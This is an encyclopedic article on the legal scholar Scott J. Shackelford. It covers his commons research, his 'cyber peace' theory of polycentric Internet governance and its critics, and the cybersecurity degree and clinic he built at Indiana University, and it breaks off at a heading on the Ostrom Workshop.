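# Scott J. Shackelford: career, cyber peace and the turn to AI governance

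## Education, doctoral research and academic career

Scott J. Shackelford is an American legal scholar at Indiana University Bloomington who writes about cybersecurity, Internet governance and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). He is a professor in the university's Kelley School of Business and became the Bloomington campus's vice chancellor for research in August 2025. His work on AI governance (the laws, standards, company practices and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI) draws on a theory that other scholars developed by studying fisheries and city services. He applied the theory to Antarctica, the seabed and outer space before he turned to computers.

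### Education and early legal work

Shackelford received a BA in economics and political science from Indiana in August 2005. His first business class there, on the legal environment of business, eventually led him to law school, he told Bleizeffer for *2022 Best 40-Under-40 MBA Professors* (2022). Before law school, he earned an MPhil in international relations at Cambridge on a Rotary scholarship (May 2006). He then attended Stanford Law School, where he co-edited the *Stanford Journal of International Law* and received his JD, the American professional law degree, in June 2009.

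He returned to Cambridge for a PhD in politics and international studies, but biographies differ on when he received it. Dorfman's magazine profile from about 2019, *IU Prof Is 'Thought Leader' In the Fight for Cyberpeace*, describes him as already holding the doctorate when he joined the Indiana faculty in 2010. According to ExpertFile, an online directory of experts, he defended his dissertation in November 2011, and his own curriculum vitae dates the degree to May 2012. The last two dates are consistent, since the degree is awarded after the defense. He started at Kelley in July 2010, so he taught there for nearly two years before he held the doctorate.

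His legal work dates from his student years and just after. He clerked in the general counsel's office at NASA's Ames centre in California from July 2007 to June 2008, writing memoranda on public-private partnerships to develop small spacecraft. In the summer of 2008 he worked in Washington for the law firm Hogan Lovells on antidumping cases, gas pipeline contracts and a challenge to a rule allowing concealed handguns in national parks. For Freedom Now, a charity that works to free prisoners of conscience, he wrote a petition to a United Nations working group on behalf of a detained Peruvian doctor. According to ExpertFile, he worked for "several multinational law firms", but his curriculum vitae lists only Hogan Lovells. He remained interested in space, and told Bleizeffer that he would probably be working for NASA if he were not a business school professor.

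### The dissertation and the problem of the commons

The dissertation was titled *Governing the Global Commons in International Law and Relations*. The global commons are areas outside any one state's control, but lawyers disagree about which areas qualify. Schrijver (2016) counts the high seas, the deep seabed, outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies, and both polar regions. Shackelford (2020), in *The Future of Frontiers*, omits the Arctic, includes the atmosphere, and notes that "some argue" for including cyberspace. He warns that people do not always use the term accurately. Antarctica is one example, since seven states claim parts of it and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze those claims without cancelling them.

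Such places interest theorists because many hold common-pool resources. These are resources that many people can use and that are hard to fence off, but that one user can deplete or damage for the others. Fish stocks are the usual example. A public good, such as the light from a lighthouse, is equally hard to fence off, but one ship's use of the light takes nothing from the next ship. The difficulty with a lighthouse is getting people to pay for it, while the difficulty with a fishery is getting them to limit their catch. *Public Goods, Common Pool Resources, and International Law* (2017), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, argues that much of what diplomats call public goods are really common-pool resources, and that the two need different legal designs.

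Suppose ten boats share a bay, and each can land a certain catch every year without depleting the stock. Taking an extra tonne earns a skipper $1,000 now but costs the fleet $3,000 in later catches, or $300 per boat. The skipper who takes it comes out $700 ahead, whatever the others do. But if all ten take an extra tonne, each earns $1,000 and loses $3,000. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to.

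After the biologist Garrett Hardin published his essay on the "tragedy of the commons" in 1968, many writers saw two solutions. The state could set quotas and send inspectors, or it could turn the bay into private property, since a single owner would bear the whole $3,000 loss and so leave the extra tonne in the water. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana, collected cases in which the users relied on neither. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, who drew lots for named fishing spots and then moved one spot along each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rotation themselves, because a man whose turn it was at a good spot would notice anyone else fishing there.

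In the imaginary bay, if the other skippers notice half of all cheating, a fine of a little over $1,400 cancels the $700 gain. A government inspector who visits now and then and catches one cheat in twenty would need a fine of more than $14,000, which the owner of a small boat might be unable to pay. Ostrom also wrote about cases where users failed to manage a shared resource, and looked for what separated them from the successes: clear limits on who may use the resource, rules that fit local conditions, monitors who answer to the users, penalties that start small, and a state that at least lets the users' rules stand. In 2009 she became the first woman to win the Nobel prize in economics.

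Her husband, Vincent Ostrom, supplied the other half of the idea. In 1961 he and his colleagues Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren argued that the dozens of overlapping towns and special districts in American metropolitan areas could serve residents well, despite looking disorderly. They called this arrangement polycentric. In polycentric governance, many partly independent bodies at different levels make the rules, rather than one central authority. In the bay, the fishers might allot the spots, the port town run the landing place, the national ministry protect the spawning season, and a treaty cover the foreign fleet offshore. In 1973 the couple founded a research centre at Indiana, now called the Ostrom Workshop, which Shackelford later led.

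In his dissertation, Shackelford applied this way of thinking to the global commons, studying how international law and politics can govern resources that no state owns. The Technology Liberation Front (2012), a technology policy blog introducing a podcast interview with him, lists Antarctica, the deep seabed and outer space among the commons he studied, and reports that he found polycentric governance effective in addressing their collective action problems.

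That is a strong conclusion, and the three regimes support it unevenly. The Antarctic regime looks fairly polycentric. Its treaty began with twelve states and has kept the continent free of military bases, and scientific bodies and later agreements on wildlife and the environment have grown up around it. The deep seabed regime is closer to central control, since a single international authority can license mining. The main outer space treaty, from 1967, forbids states to claim territory but created no body to enforce the ban.

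Orbits fit the fishery comparison best, though not completely. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own ageing weather satellites about 500 miles up, adding more than 35,000 pieces of debris, according to the abstract of a 2014 article by Shackelford that ExpertFile reproduces. As with the extra tonne of fish, the state that runs the test gets the whole benefit, while the debris threatens everyone's satellites. But the ten skippers meet on the quay every morning and can shame or exclude a cheat. Spacefaring states are also few, but some are military rivals, and nobody can bar one of them from orbit. It is unclear whether findings from small commons hold at this scale. Under a polycentric approach, national licensing agencies, insurers and engineering bodies can each tighten their own rules without waiting for a treaty that the rivals may never sign. Such measures may well reduce careless littering,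 but they would have done little to stop a deliberate weapons test.

Shackelford had been working towards the subject for years. In 2006, while at Cambridge, he published a piece on property rights in the commons. In February 2009, while still at law school, he published *The Tragedy of the Common Heritage of Mankind*, on the deep seabed, the Arctic, Antarctica and outer space. The title combines Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" with the common heritage of mankind, a legal principle under which certain areas belong to humanity as a whole, no state may take them over, and all should share in what they yield. The article contrasts these areas with the usual order of international law, in which states have divided the world into territories since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. According to the article, the international commons escaped this division because the great powers cared more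 about free passage than ownership. The view of Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist who argued in 1609 that the sea was open to all, had prevailed. By 2011 Shackelford was less sure that it would last. In the title of an article, he asked whether Grotius's English opponent, John Selden, had been right that states could close off parts of the sea.

### From the seabed to cyber attacks

Shackelford began a second line of work in 2009, the same year as the common heritage article, with "From Nuclear War to Net War: Analogizing Cyber Attacks in International Law", published in the *Berkeley Journal of International Law* (his curriculum vitae puts "Net War" first). He considered how a state may lawfully respond to attacks like those that disabled Estonian government, bank and news websites in the spring of 2007. No treaty dealt with the matter, so he drew analogies from treaties on other subjects,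 including nuclear weapons, outer space and the sea. He argued for a new international agreement on state-sponsored cyber attacks. According to his curriculum vitae, the article had been cited more than a hundred times by March 2015.

An agreement of that kind would run into the problem of proof, which he took up next in an article on state responsibility. Governments can act through hackers they do not employ, and international courts have differed on how much control makes a state legally responsible for what such groups do. The International Court of Justice uses the stricter test, which requires that the state had effective control of the particular operation. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only overall control of the group. Under the stricter test, a government that arms and encourages hackers but lets them choose the targets would probably escape responsibility.

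The dissertation's theory allowed progress without first settling either question. According to The Technology Liberation Front, Shackelford noticed similarities between the physical commons and the Internet, and was drawn to polycentric governance as an answer to collective action problems online, especially in security. He contrasted it with the more state-centred approach then gaining support in forums such as the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. This was a considerable shift of emphasis, as he had recently called for a treaty among states.

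The comparison is imperfect because nobody owns the high seas, while every cable and server has an owner and stands on some state's territory or is registered to someone. The incentives are more alike. A company that neglects to update its computers saves money, and when criminals take over the machines and use them to attack someone else, the victim bears most of the cost. The skipper in the bay has similar incentives, and the similarity holds whether or not cyberspace is legally a commons. Shackelford based his later work on "cyber peace", a secure Internet that respects human rights, on these incentives.

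### Posts, fellowships and awards

Shackelford joined Kelley as an assistant professor of business law and ethics in July 2010, and became an associate professor in July 2016 and a full professor in July 2022. He taught the legal environment of business, the subject that had first drawn him to the law, and created courses on sustainability law and cybersecurity law. In 2023 he became a Provost Professor, a title that Indiana gives for distinction in both teaching and research and that he keeps for the rest of his career there. He was the first at his school to receive it, according to the Kelley School of Business. The year is inferred from the school's undated announcement, which also congratulates a colleague, Sagar Samtani, on a prize that Indiana University (2023) lists among that year's awards.

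He ran research centres and degree programmes alongside his teaching. According to the Ostrom Workshop, he became associate vice president and vice chancellor for research on 4 August 2025, reporting to both the university's vice president for research and the Bloomington chancellor.

Three fellowships took him away from Indiana for a few months each. From August to December 2013 he was at the University of Notre Dame's interdisciplinary Institute for Advanced Study, where he worked on sustainable development and the ethics of cybersecurity, including cyber warfare. From August to December 2014 he was at the Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre at Stanford. His project, "Toward a State-Centric Cyberspace?", examined what national cybersecurity strategies contribute to peace online, and he and Andraz Kastelic published an article on the same question in 2016. The subject was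 useful for someone with his views, since governments were not going to leave the Internet to bottom-up arrangements.

Shackelford's third fellowship, from August 2016 to February 2017, spanned the 2016 presidential election. It was with the Cyber Security Project at Harvard's Belfer Center, a research centre on science and international affairs at the Kennedy School of Government. With Michael Sulmeyer, Ben Buchanan, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and others, he wrote an article on whether the United States should classify elections as critical infrastructure, a category of systems that the Department of Homeland Security helps to protect. The department added voting machines in January 2017, as Dorfman notes, before the article appeared. Shackelford remained an affiliate of the Belfer Center after the fellowship.

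He has had a longer but looser link with Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, a law school centre on technology and public policy. His curriculum vitae, from about 2022, lists him as an affiliate scholar from 2014 onwards, and the centre describes his focus there as cybersecurity, electronic surveillance and privacy. He was also a term member of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy institute in New York, from 2014 to 2019.

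Most of his prizes came early in his career. He won an Indiana University teaching award in 2011 and the university's Outstanding Junior Faculty Award in 2014. In 2015 he received the junior scholar's Elinor Ostrom Award, for work on the governance of shared resources, and the Hoeber Memorial Award for the best article in a volume of the *American Business Law Journal*. The winning article proposed using bilateral investment treaties to protect trade secrets from hackers. ExpertFile dates his Rotary scholarship and a Stanford prize for writing on civil rights to 2015, but he received them in 2006 and 2009 respectively.

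## Cyber peace: the books, the argument and its critics

Between 2014 and 2022 Shackelford wrote or edited four books on cybersecurity and Internet governance, three of them with "cyber peace" in the title. Bloom Magazine credits him with helping to coin the term while he worked on the first. That credit is generous, since Shackelford, Douzet and Ankersen (2022), in their *Introduction* to the last of the four, note uses of the term as early as 2005 and say that a programme at the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Sciences in December 2008 helped to crystallise the idea. Shackelford's contribution was to define the term more fully and attach a theory of governance to it.

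### What counts as cyber peace

In *Exploring the Meaning of "Cyber Peace"*, Shackelford (2014) described a network of institutions at several levels that would clarify the rules for companies and countries and reduce the risk of conflict, crime and espionage online "to levels comparable to other business and national security risks". This is a modest target, because some theft and spying would remain, as they do offline. By 2022 he and his co-editors had defined cyber peace as a polycentric system (one with many partly independent rule-makers) that respects human rights and freedoms, spreads Internet access along with good security practice, strengthens governance by bringing governments, companies and civil society together, and promotes stability and sustainable development.

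The absence of cyberwar, which Shackelford calls "negative" cyber peace, is therefore not enough. The distinction between negative and positive peace comes from peace studies. Johan Galtung, who helped found that field, argued in 1969 that violence includes avoidable harm. A death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was probably unavoidable, but the same death today, when medicine is available, counts as violence in his sense. By similar reasoning, a hospital that loses its records through a flaw nobody knew about has had bad luck. But if a free fix had existed for years and nobody had helped the hospital install it, cyberspace was falling short of peace, even with no states in conflict.

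The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) defined cyber peace partly as a "wholesome state of tranquility". In *How Businesses Can Promote Cyber Peace*, Shackelford, Fort and Prenkert (2015) called such tranquility desirable but politically unlikely, and technically infeasible on a network with no centre.

Deterrence is narrower than cyber peace. It means threatening attackers with punishment so that they hold back, and Shackelford accepts sanctions and countermeasures as tools. But threats do not repair vulnerable computers or bring anyone online, and they do little to stop a government from spying on its own citizens. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which the US Congress created to devise a national strategy, proposed "layered deterrence" in 2020 with more than eighty recommendations. Shackelford and his co-editors point out that the commission never mentioned cyber peace in its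 report.

### A commons with owners

Shackelford (2014), in *Managing Cyber Attacks in International Law, Business, and Relations*, made the full case for governing cyberspace through many bodies at once. His argument starts from the idea that cyberspace resembles a shared resource. The attack on Dyn on 21 October 2016, two years after the book appeared, illustrates this. Attackers used hijacked household devices, such as cameras, to flood Dyn, a company that helped direct Internet users to websites. The cameras' owners hardly noticed, while Dyn and the many businesses that relied on it suffered the harm. Spam is similar because it costs the sender almost nothing and uses up other people's capacity. Shackelford (2016), in *On Climate Change and Cyber Attacks*, adds that the losses fall mainly on a few countries, while others become havens for criminals and have less reason to act.

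The US Defense Department, NATO and the governments of Japan and India have called cyberspace a global commons. The obvious objection concerns ownership and territory. As the computer scientist Seymour Goodman put it, "cyberspace comes to ground somewhere". In *Cyber War and Peace*, the proposal for his next book on the subject, Shackelford (2017) largely agreed with this objection. He called cyberspace at best a "pseudo commons", made up of overlapping clubs that can each shut people out. A company network is one such club, and a country that filters foreign websites is trying to become another.

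This reply gives up the legal claim and keeps the economic one. That is probably the right choice, but ownership and jurisdiction strengthen the case for national regulation. Ostrom's fishers had to police the bay themselves because the state was far away or ill-informed, whereas a government can order the network operators on its territory to disconnect dangerous devices. Shackelford partly accepted this. *Toward a State-Centric Cyber Peace* (Shackelford and Kastelic, 2016) compared 34 national cybersecurity strategies and began from a growing consensus that states bear increasing responsibility for security online.

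### The case against a single treaty

Shackelford thought a worldwide agreement on cyberattacks was unlikely, even though the attacks cross borders. His best evidence was a conference that the ITU held in Dubai in December 2012 to revise its telecommunications rules. The ITU's 193 member states split between those that wanted more government control of the Internet and those that wanted less, and only 89 signed the final text.

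An arms treaty would be harder still. Negotiators would have to define a cyber weapon, even though the same software and skills serve both attack and defence. Inspectors could not count programs as they count missiles. The strongest states also gain from the lack of rules. Jason Healey, a historian of cyber conflict, said in 2014 that the US government liked the "Wild West" because "it lets us do more attack and exploitation".

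Elinor Ostrom and others had cited laboratory experiments in which rules imposed from outside "crowded out" people's willingness to cooperate. Shackelford also feared that a single treaty body would do the same to good practices that engineers and companies had worked out for themselves. This part of his argument is weaker than the part about politics, because results from volunteers in a laboratory may not apply to governments and multinational firms.

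Later events support him on state attacks and count somewhat against him on crime. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime had 41 members by his count in 2016 and was still growing, although it lets states opt out of some provisions. The UN General Assembly adopted its own cybercrime convention in December 2024. Neither treaty stops governments from hacking one another. About 150 countries agreed on draft norms for state behaviour in March 2021, but the norms are not binding. In the closing chapter of the 2022 volume, Frédérick Douzet, Aude Géry and François Delerue blame the slow progress on states' wish to keep their ability to attack.

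### How a voluntary standard spreads

Shackelford proposed overlapping action by firms, states and international bodies instead of a single treaty. An article that preceded the book (Shackelford 2013) drew its case studies from bodies that already ran parts of the Internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group of engineers, writes voluntary technical standards. ICANN, a Californian non-profit, coordinates website names and has some power to enforce its decisions, while the ITU is an intergovernmental body.

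The 2014 book says that local self-organisation by engineers and companies can fall short, and it gives regulators "an important role". His proposals included a forum, modelled on one for large emitters of greenhouse gases, where the leading cyber powers would agree not to target the financial system, air traffic control or energy supplies. He also suggested free security software, stronger treaties on legal assistance, and clauses on trade secrets in investment agreements.

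Shackelford uses a US cybersecurity framework as one example of how the pieces might work together. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published it in February 2014 for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The framework brought together existing industry standards, and its use was voluntary for companies. Shackelford noted in 2016 that other countries were considering a similar approach. In a 2015 article in the *Texas International Law Journal*, he and three co-authors asked whether the framework might come to define reasonable care in law.

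A hypothetical software supplier would have to spend $50,000 a year to follow the framework, which would save it $20,000 a year in losses from break-ins and save its customers $100,000. Left to itself, the supplier won't follow the framework, since it would be $30,000 a year worse off. A large customer can change that by requiring the framework in a contract that earns the supplier more than $30,000 a year in profit. A court can also change it, because negligence cases consider whether a company took reasonable care, and an injured customer can point to a well-known standard that the supplier ignored. If the supplier expects to pay for its customers' losses, ignoring the framework saves it $50,000 but costs it $120,000.

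Governments can add further reasons to adopt the NIST framework. Ohio passed a law in 2018 that gives companies a defence in some data breach cases if they follow it or a comparable standard. A 2017 executive order required US federal agencies to use it, and Italian experts had built a national framework on it in 2015. None of these bodies needed the others' permission, which is the main attraction of the polycentric approach. But adoption is easier to observe than security, since a company can formally follow a framework without being secure. A small firm with no powerful customers and little fear of lawsuits may also never feel pressure to adopt one.

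### Gaps, duplication and accountability

Many rule-makers can also get in each other's way. Robert Keohane and David Victor, political scientists who studied climate agreements, warned that fragmented systems can produce "gridlock rather than innovation", and Shackelford repeats the warning in his 2016 article. Data breaches in the United States show how rules can pile up where governments are already active but leave gaps elsewhere. A company that loses customer records may have to work through the separate notification laws of all fifty states, while the thief may live in a country that will not prosecute.

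Shackelford illustrates a related worry, accountability, with the example of Jon Postel, an engineer who had long looked after the Internet's master list of addresses. The system was informal and depended on trust in him. In January 1998, Postel redirected some of its traffic to a computer at his university and called it a test. Few people noticed, but he could have made every ".com" address vanish for much of the world. He reversed the change within days, but only after a White House adviser threatened him and the university with legal liability.

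ICANN took over later that year, with more formal procedures and a wider range of participants. Renée Marlin-Bennett, in *Cyber Peace* (2022), doubts that this kind of arrangement is fair. She argues that industry has far more say at ICANN than ordinary users do, because companies bring greater resources. She also traces the word "stakeholder" to engineering and business management, where nobody assumed that participants should be equal in the way citizens of a democracy are. Her point weakens the analogy with Ostrom's fisheries, where the people who made the rules were mostly the ones who had to follow them.

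Poor countries may do worst. Shackelford borrows Garrett Hardin's phrase "lifeboat ethics" for the danger that those who cannot pay for security get left behind. He proposes that the cyber powers take on heavier duties, while poorer states pass cybercrime laws and set up emergency response teams. Yet a polycentric system has no body that can make the rich countries pay, and he recognises that poorer ones may struggle without a multilateral framework. On this point his argument leads back towards the kind of broad agreement he considers unlikely.

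His general defence is that the present patchwork is better than no rules at all. He cites the growth of online commerce, the rarity of cyber terrorism and the absence of real cyber war, while acknowledging losses of more than $400 billion a year from crime and espionage. The list is fair, but comparing the patchwork with no rules is a weak test. Stricter national regulation is a harder comparison, and the 2016 article does not settle which is better.

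### What the later books added

Shackelford admitted in his 2017 proposal that the 2014 book had little on how other international spaces work. *Governing New Frontiers in the Information Age* (2020) was meant to fill that gap by covering the deep seabed, outer space and the atmosphere. Its opening chapter, *Governance at the Frontiers of International Relations* (2020), discusses what cyberspace shares with these places and how it differs from them. The most concrete idea in the proposal came from the 2015 Paris climate agreement, under which each country sets its own target. Governments could likewise make cybersecurity pledges suited to their circumstances, then meet to compare them. These pledges would be harder to check than climate targets because countries keep their hacking secret, whereas outsiders can estimate emissions fairly well.

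*The Internet of Things: What Everyone Needs to Know* (2020) brought the subject to general readers and covered the devices in their homes. According to a Microsoft estimate in the proposal, the number of connected devices would rise from 11 billion in 2013 to 50 billion in 2020. Any of them can be hijacked, as cameras were in the Dyn attack. A manufacturer sells a camera once and gains little by repairing its software five years later, and most buyers cannot judge its security before buying it. In a related chapter, *Governing the Internet of Everything*, Shackelford applied Ostrom's framework for comparing institutions to such devices. The framework is useful partly because it offers a common vocabulary to people who write rules for "cybersecurity" or "critical infrastructure", who often mean different things by those words.

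The edited volume *Cyber Peace* (2022) set out the four-part definition and included work by other scholars testing it. Some of their findings are hard to reconcile with the definition. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen used a war game survey and a case study to argue that cyber operations can calm a crisis, because they let leaders respond without sending troops or missiles. If so, fewer attacks would not always mean more peace. Jessica Steinberg, Cyanne Loyle and Federica Carugati examined governments that use digital tools against their own people. A polycentric system relies on those same governments to help make its rules.

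### Is the idea too broad to measure?

Some of the endorsements on the publisher's page for the 2014 book contain mild reservations. Michael Schmitt, who directed the *Tallinn Manual* project on international law and cyber operations, called the argument novel but wrote that "every reader may not be convinced". Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, found the book thought-provoking "even when you disagree with him". Shackelford also lists a review by Charles Bjork for the American Association of Law Libraries and James A. Stever's review of *Governing New Frontiers* in *Choice*.

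Marlin-Bennett gives the most thorough criticism, in the first chapter of the volume Shackelford co-edited. She supports the aims but argues that the four parts of the definition are different kinds of thing: a set of rights, the spread of a technology, a preferred form of government, and a mixture of stability and development. She would leave out ordinary cybercrime, since a peaceful society still has some crime. She also worries that the word "peace" makes better passwords seem as important as ending real violence.

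As a result, cyber peace is hard to measure. Suppose a country brings ten million people online with cheap phones, and fraud doubles. Access has improved but security has worsened, and the definition gives no weights for deciding whether the country is now closer to cyber peace. Marlin-Bennett draws on the political scientist Paul Diehl, who similarly complained that many components of "positive peace" in general lack data and agreed indicators.

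She also borrows Diehl's warning against confusing what peace is with what causes it. The 2022 definition is most vulnerable to this criticism because it makes cyber peace "a polycentric system", so a central authority that protected rights and nearly eliminated attacks would not qualify. If polycentric governance is part of the definition, nobody can test whether it produces cyber peace. Shackelford could avoid the problem by defining cyber peace through outcomes, such as losses, access and respect for rights, and treating polycentric governance as one possible means.

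Shackelford has responded in part by accepting that the term is vague. He and his co-editors compare cyber peace to the similarly loose term "sustainable development" and describe it as a process with no end point. He has also addressed the shortage of evidence in a chapter with Anne Boustead, which explains that companies have little reason to reveal their security decisions and recommends publishing data more widely and forming more partnerships between researchers and industry. Better data would help researchers measure attacks and losses, but would not help them choose the weights.

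### An institute in Geneva and a board in Washington

The CyberPeace Institute, a non-governmental organisation, opened in Geneva in 2019. It concentrates on protecting civilians and responding to attacks, and also works to strengthen international law and norms. Shackelford worked with its staff as an editor when four of them wrote a chapter on accountability for the 2022 volume. The shared name is weak evidence that he inspired the institute, since others had used the term before him. Marlin-Bennett's criticism also applies to the institute, because in her view a quick response to an attack limits the damage but does not create peace.

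Shackelford also argued for a US board to investigate serious cyber incidents. He and Austin Brady made the case for a "National Cybersecurity Safety Board" in a 2018 article. The model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents and recommends changes, but does not punish anyone. Airlines and manufacturers everywhere can then learn from one company's crash. Companies that suffer a cyber attack often keep the details to themselves, which leaves others vulnerable to the same method.

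President Biden ordered the creation of a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2021. Greene (2025), who led the team that drafted the order, describes the board's design in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*. He does not mention Shackelford, who was one of several advocates of the idea. The board brought together officials and private experts. It completed three reviews, covering a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, the Lapsus$ hacking group, and a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese hackers stole tens of thousands of emails from US government accounts hosted by Microsoft.

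The Microsoft report, published in March 2024, is the best evidence for the model. The board found that the company could have prevented the intrusion, and criticised its security culture. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told all staff to put security ahead of other priorities. The board relied on Microsoft's cooperation because it had no power to compel evidence. Greene wants it to have a limited power to do so, in case a future company refuses to cooperate.

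He also sees a limit to the comparison with plane crashes, because a crash is over when investigators arrive, while hackers may still be inside the network. During the board's fourth review, of Chinese intrusions into US telecommunications companies, some victims feared that the government agency helping them would pass what they said to the board. An investigation meant to spread information could therefore make companies more secretive. Greene suggests waiting until an incident is over before reviewing it, and moving the board's staff away from that agency.

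The Cyber Safety Review Board never finished its fourth review. In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed every member of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory boards, as Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quoted a phrase from the department's memo, "eliminating the misuse of resources". Critics, including Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security*, objected that the decision had derailed the telecommunications inquiry. Barnabi's *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* reported that a group of lawmakers including Senator Mark Warner had asked the department to re-establish the board.

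By mid-September 2025 the administration had appointed no new members, but it had kept the executive order the board was based on, so the board still formally existed. Congress created the NTSB by statute and gave it the power to demand evidence. The cyber board had no statutory basis and no such power, and a single memo was enough to stop its work.

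## Leading the Ostrom Workshop and Indiana's cybersecurity programmes

Shackelford was building new institutions at Indiana while proposing others to governments. The first was a master's degree in cybersecurity risk management, which began in autumn 2017 with him as chair. He went on to found a clinic that gives free security advice and to run two of the university's research centres.

### A degree across three schools

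The degree brings together the Kelley School of Business, the Maurer School of Law and what is now the Luddy School of Informatics, Computing and Engineering. Shackelford explained in a sponsored article in the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that all three already offered cybersecurity certificates, which the founders combined into one programme. His reason was that policymakers and technical specialists often discuss similar problems but "use totally different languages" (quoted in Stanford CIS's *New master's degree provides practical approaches to policy, legal and ethical cybersecurity*). He made a similar complaint about vocabulary in his research on connected devices.

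Students need 30 credits to graduate. According to Indiana University's *Curriculum*, they take at least six in technical security, six in managing the risks of information technology, and six in law and policy. They earn another three through a consulting project for a real organisation and choose the remaining nine. The requirements mean that lawyers have to learn some computing and programmers some law. Students can attend in Bloomington or online, and may take from one to five years. Most take about two and a half.

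At first, the teaching was mainly online, with residential weeks in Bloomington and Washington. Inside INdiana Business' *IU Adding Cybersecurity Masters* reported that the consulting project would familiarise students with the NIST framework, a voluntary standard that features in Shackelford's work on cyber peace. The clients are mostly Indiana agencies, local governments and schools, although Shackelford has also mentioned Microsoft and NATO.

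Shackelford's second term as chair ended in August 2022, and Apu Kapadia, who studies privacy, succeeded him. By then the degree had concentrations in technology, business, law and AI, and students could combine it with a law degree or a master's in public affairs. Indiana University also credits the programme with paid internships funded by the Hewlett Foundation, consulting trips to Australia and Estonia, and a $2.25 million CyberCorps award to recruit and train security staff for government.

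The programme remains small. Cybersecurity Dive expected total graduates to pass 100 by May 2023, and Fortune's *Indiana University*, part of a guide to online degrees, put the total at nearly 150 by May 2025. That is about 25 graduates a year. The number of students enrolled at any one time is less clear.

Fortune also reports that the programme accepts 77% of applicants and that 75% of its students graduate. Many of the online students already have jobs, which may partly explain why about a quarter do not finish. The guide is one of the few outside assessments of the degree, but it does not measure what students learn, and Fortune may earn money from links to the courses it lists.

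### How the clinic works

A cybersecurity clinic is a course in which supervised students help local governments, charities and other organisations manage cyber risk. The idea comes from law and medical schools, where students have long represented or treated people who could not otherwise pay. Shackelford had already seen a version of it work in Speedway, Indiana, where students advised the town council on privacy and secure access to data. He said in EdScoop's *Cybersecurity clinic at Indiana U. positions itself as regional hub* (2019) that the council adopted "the vast majority" of their recommendations.

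The clinic opened in the autumn of 2019. According to Inside INdiana Business' *IU Launches Cybersecurity Clinic*, the Hewlett Foundation gave $340,000 and the state's economic development corporation promised to match up to $225,000.

Any organisation can apply to the clinic, but it gives priority to critical infrastructure and to community organisations with few resources, according to *Indiana University Cybersecurity Clinic*, an entry in a list of volunteer security services from CISA, a US government agency. There is a waiting list. The clinic has no staff for emergencies, so an organisation under attack has to go elsewhere, but the clinic offers to help improve procedures afterwards, according to IU Cybersecurity Clinic's *Application Submitted*.

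The clinic then assigns a team of four to six students and at least one faculty member to work with the client for 14 to 16 weeks. Isak Nti Asare, the clinic's executive director, described the process in a 2026 local television report, ABC57's *How IU’s Cybersecurity Clinic is addressing ‘cyber hygiene’ while training students*. The students first learn how the organisation works and what it needs. They assess its risks with the people who run it, then recommend changes to its policies, its procedures and its plans for responding to an attack. Alongside this work, they take a three-credit course on risk frameworks, cybersecurity and privacy law, and incident response, according to Indiana University's *Cybersecurity Clinic*.

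Students adapt their advice to the client's budget. Liam Kruis, an undergraduate, told ABC57 that the small non-profit he assessed had little money for security software, so he separated what it could do now from what would have to wait. In Jasper, a rural town, students helped officials decide how to choose an emergency alert system, according to Indiana University's *Student Spotlight* (2024). Google's Adkins (2024) writes in *New investments to help build the U.S. cybersecurity workforce* that other students helped a local fire department plan for an attack on its online communications. The clinic has also advised policymakers in Kosovo, Ghana and Macedonia.

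Shackelford's polycentric approach might otherwise miss these clients, since a village council or a small charity seldom faces pressure from big customers or the courts. Free advice lowers their cost of improving, but it does not cover the equipment that the students recommend, and the team leaves at the end of the semester.

In October 2023 Google's philanthropic arm gave the clinic $500,000, one of ten equal grants to American colleges and universities. Google also offered mentors, scholarships for its security certificate, and hardware keys that protect online accounts. According to the Ostrom Workshop, the clinic then had about 40 graduate students and planned to use the money to add about 40 undergraduates. When the clinic opened, Shackelford had mentioned 100 students to WIBC, an Indiana radio station. He may have been counting more broadly or being optimistic.

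Asare says the clinic has about 20 clients a year. Seven academic years at that pace would make about 140 by the summer of 2026, but the early years were probably slower. Indiana University's *IU Cybersecurity Clinic helps rural organizations strengthen digital security* (2026) describes a course that Asare also led for rural organisations in southern Indiana in the autumn of 2025. Shackelford's role has become less prominent. The university called him the clinic's academic director in August 2022, when Asare was already its director.

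### From one clinic to sixty

The university's description of the clinic as the first of its kind is true only in a narrow sense. The University of California, Berkeley, opened a clinic in 2018 for non-profits at risk of politically motivated attacks, according to Cybil Portal's *The Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics*. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology started one for small New England towns in 2019, the same year as Indiana.

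In 2021 these three universities and the University of Alabama began a forum to share what they had learned, which became the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics. Craig Newmark Philanthropies gave it $1.725 million over three years, and Indiana took on writing a toolkit for colleges that wanted to start a clinic, according to Indiana University's *IU's Cybersecurity Clinic to help colleges and universities build cybersecurity clinics* (2022). By June 2026 the consortium had more than 60 clinics in eight countries, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Collective Impact* (2026) by the Inland Cyber Defense Clinic, a member.

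Together, the clinics helped 713 organisations in 2025, according to Claremont Graduate University (2026). Indiana's 20 or so clients would be about 3% of that total, so Indiana's greatest contribution may have been helping other universities copy the model. Shackelford shares the credit for that with the other founders.

It is harder to tell whether the clients are safer. The published totals cover organisations and students, not attacks prevented, and a recommendation helps only if the client acts on it. CISA lists the Indiana clinic but states that it does not vouch for the effectiveness of the services on its list. The Speedway council's vote is better evidence than a client count, but the account of it comes from Shackelford himself, and it concerned a project that preceded the clinic.

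### The Ostrom Workshop

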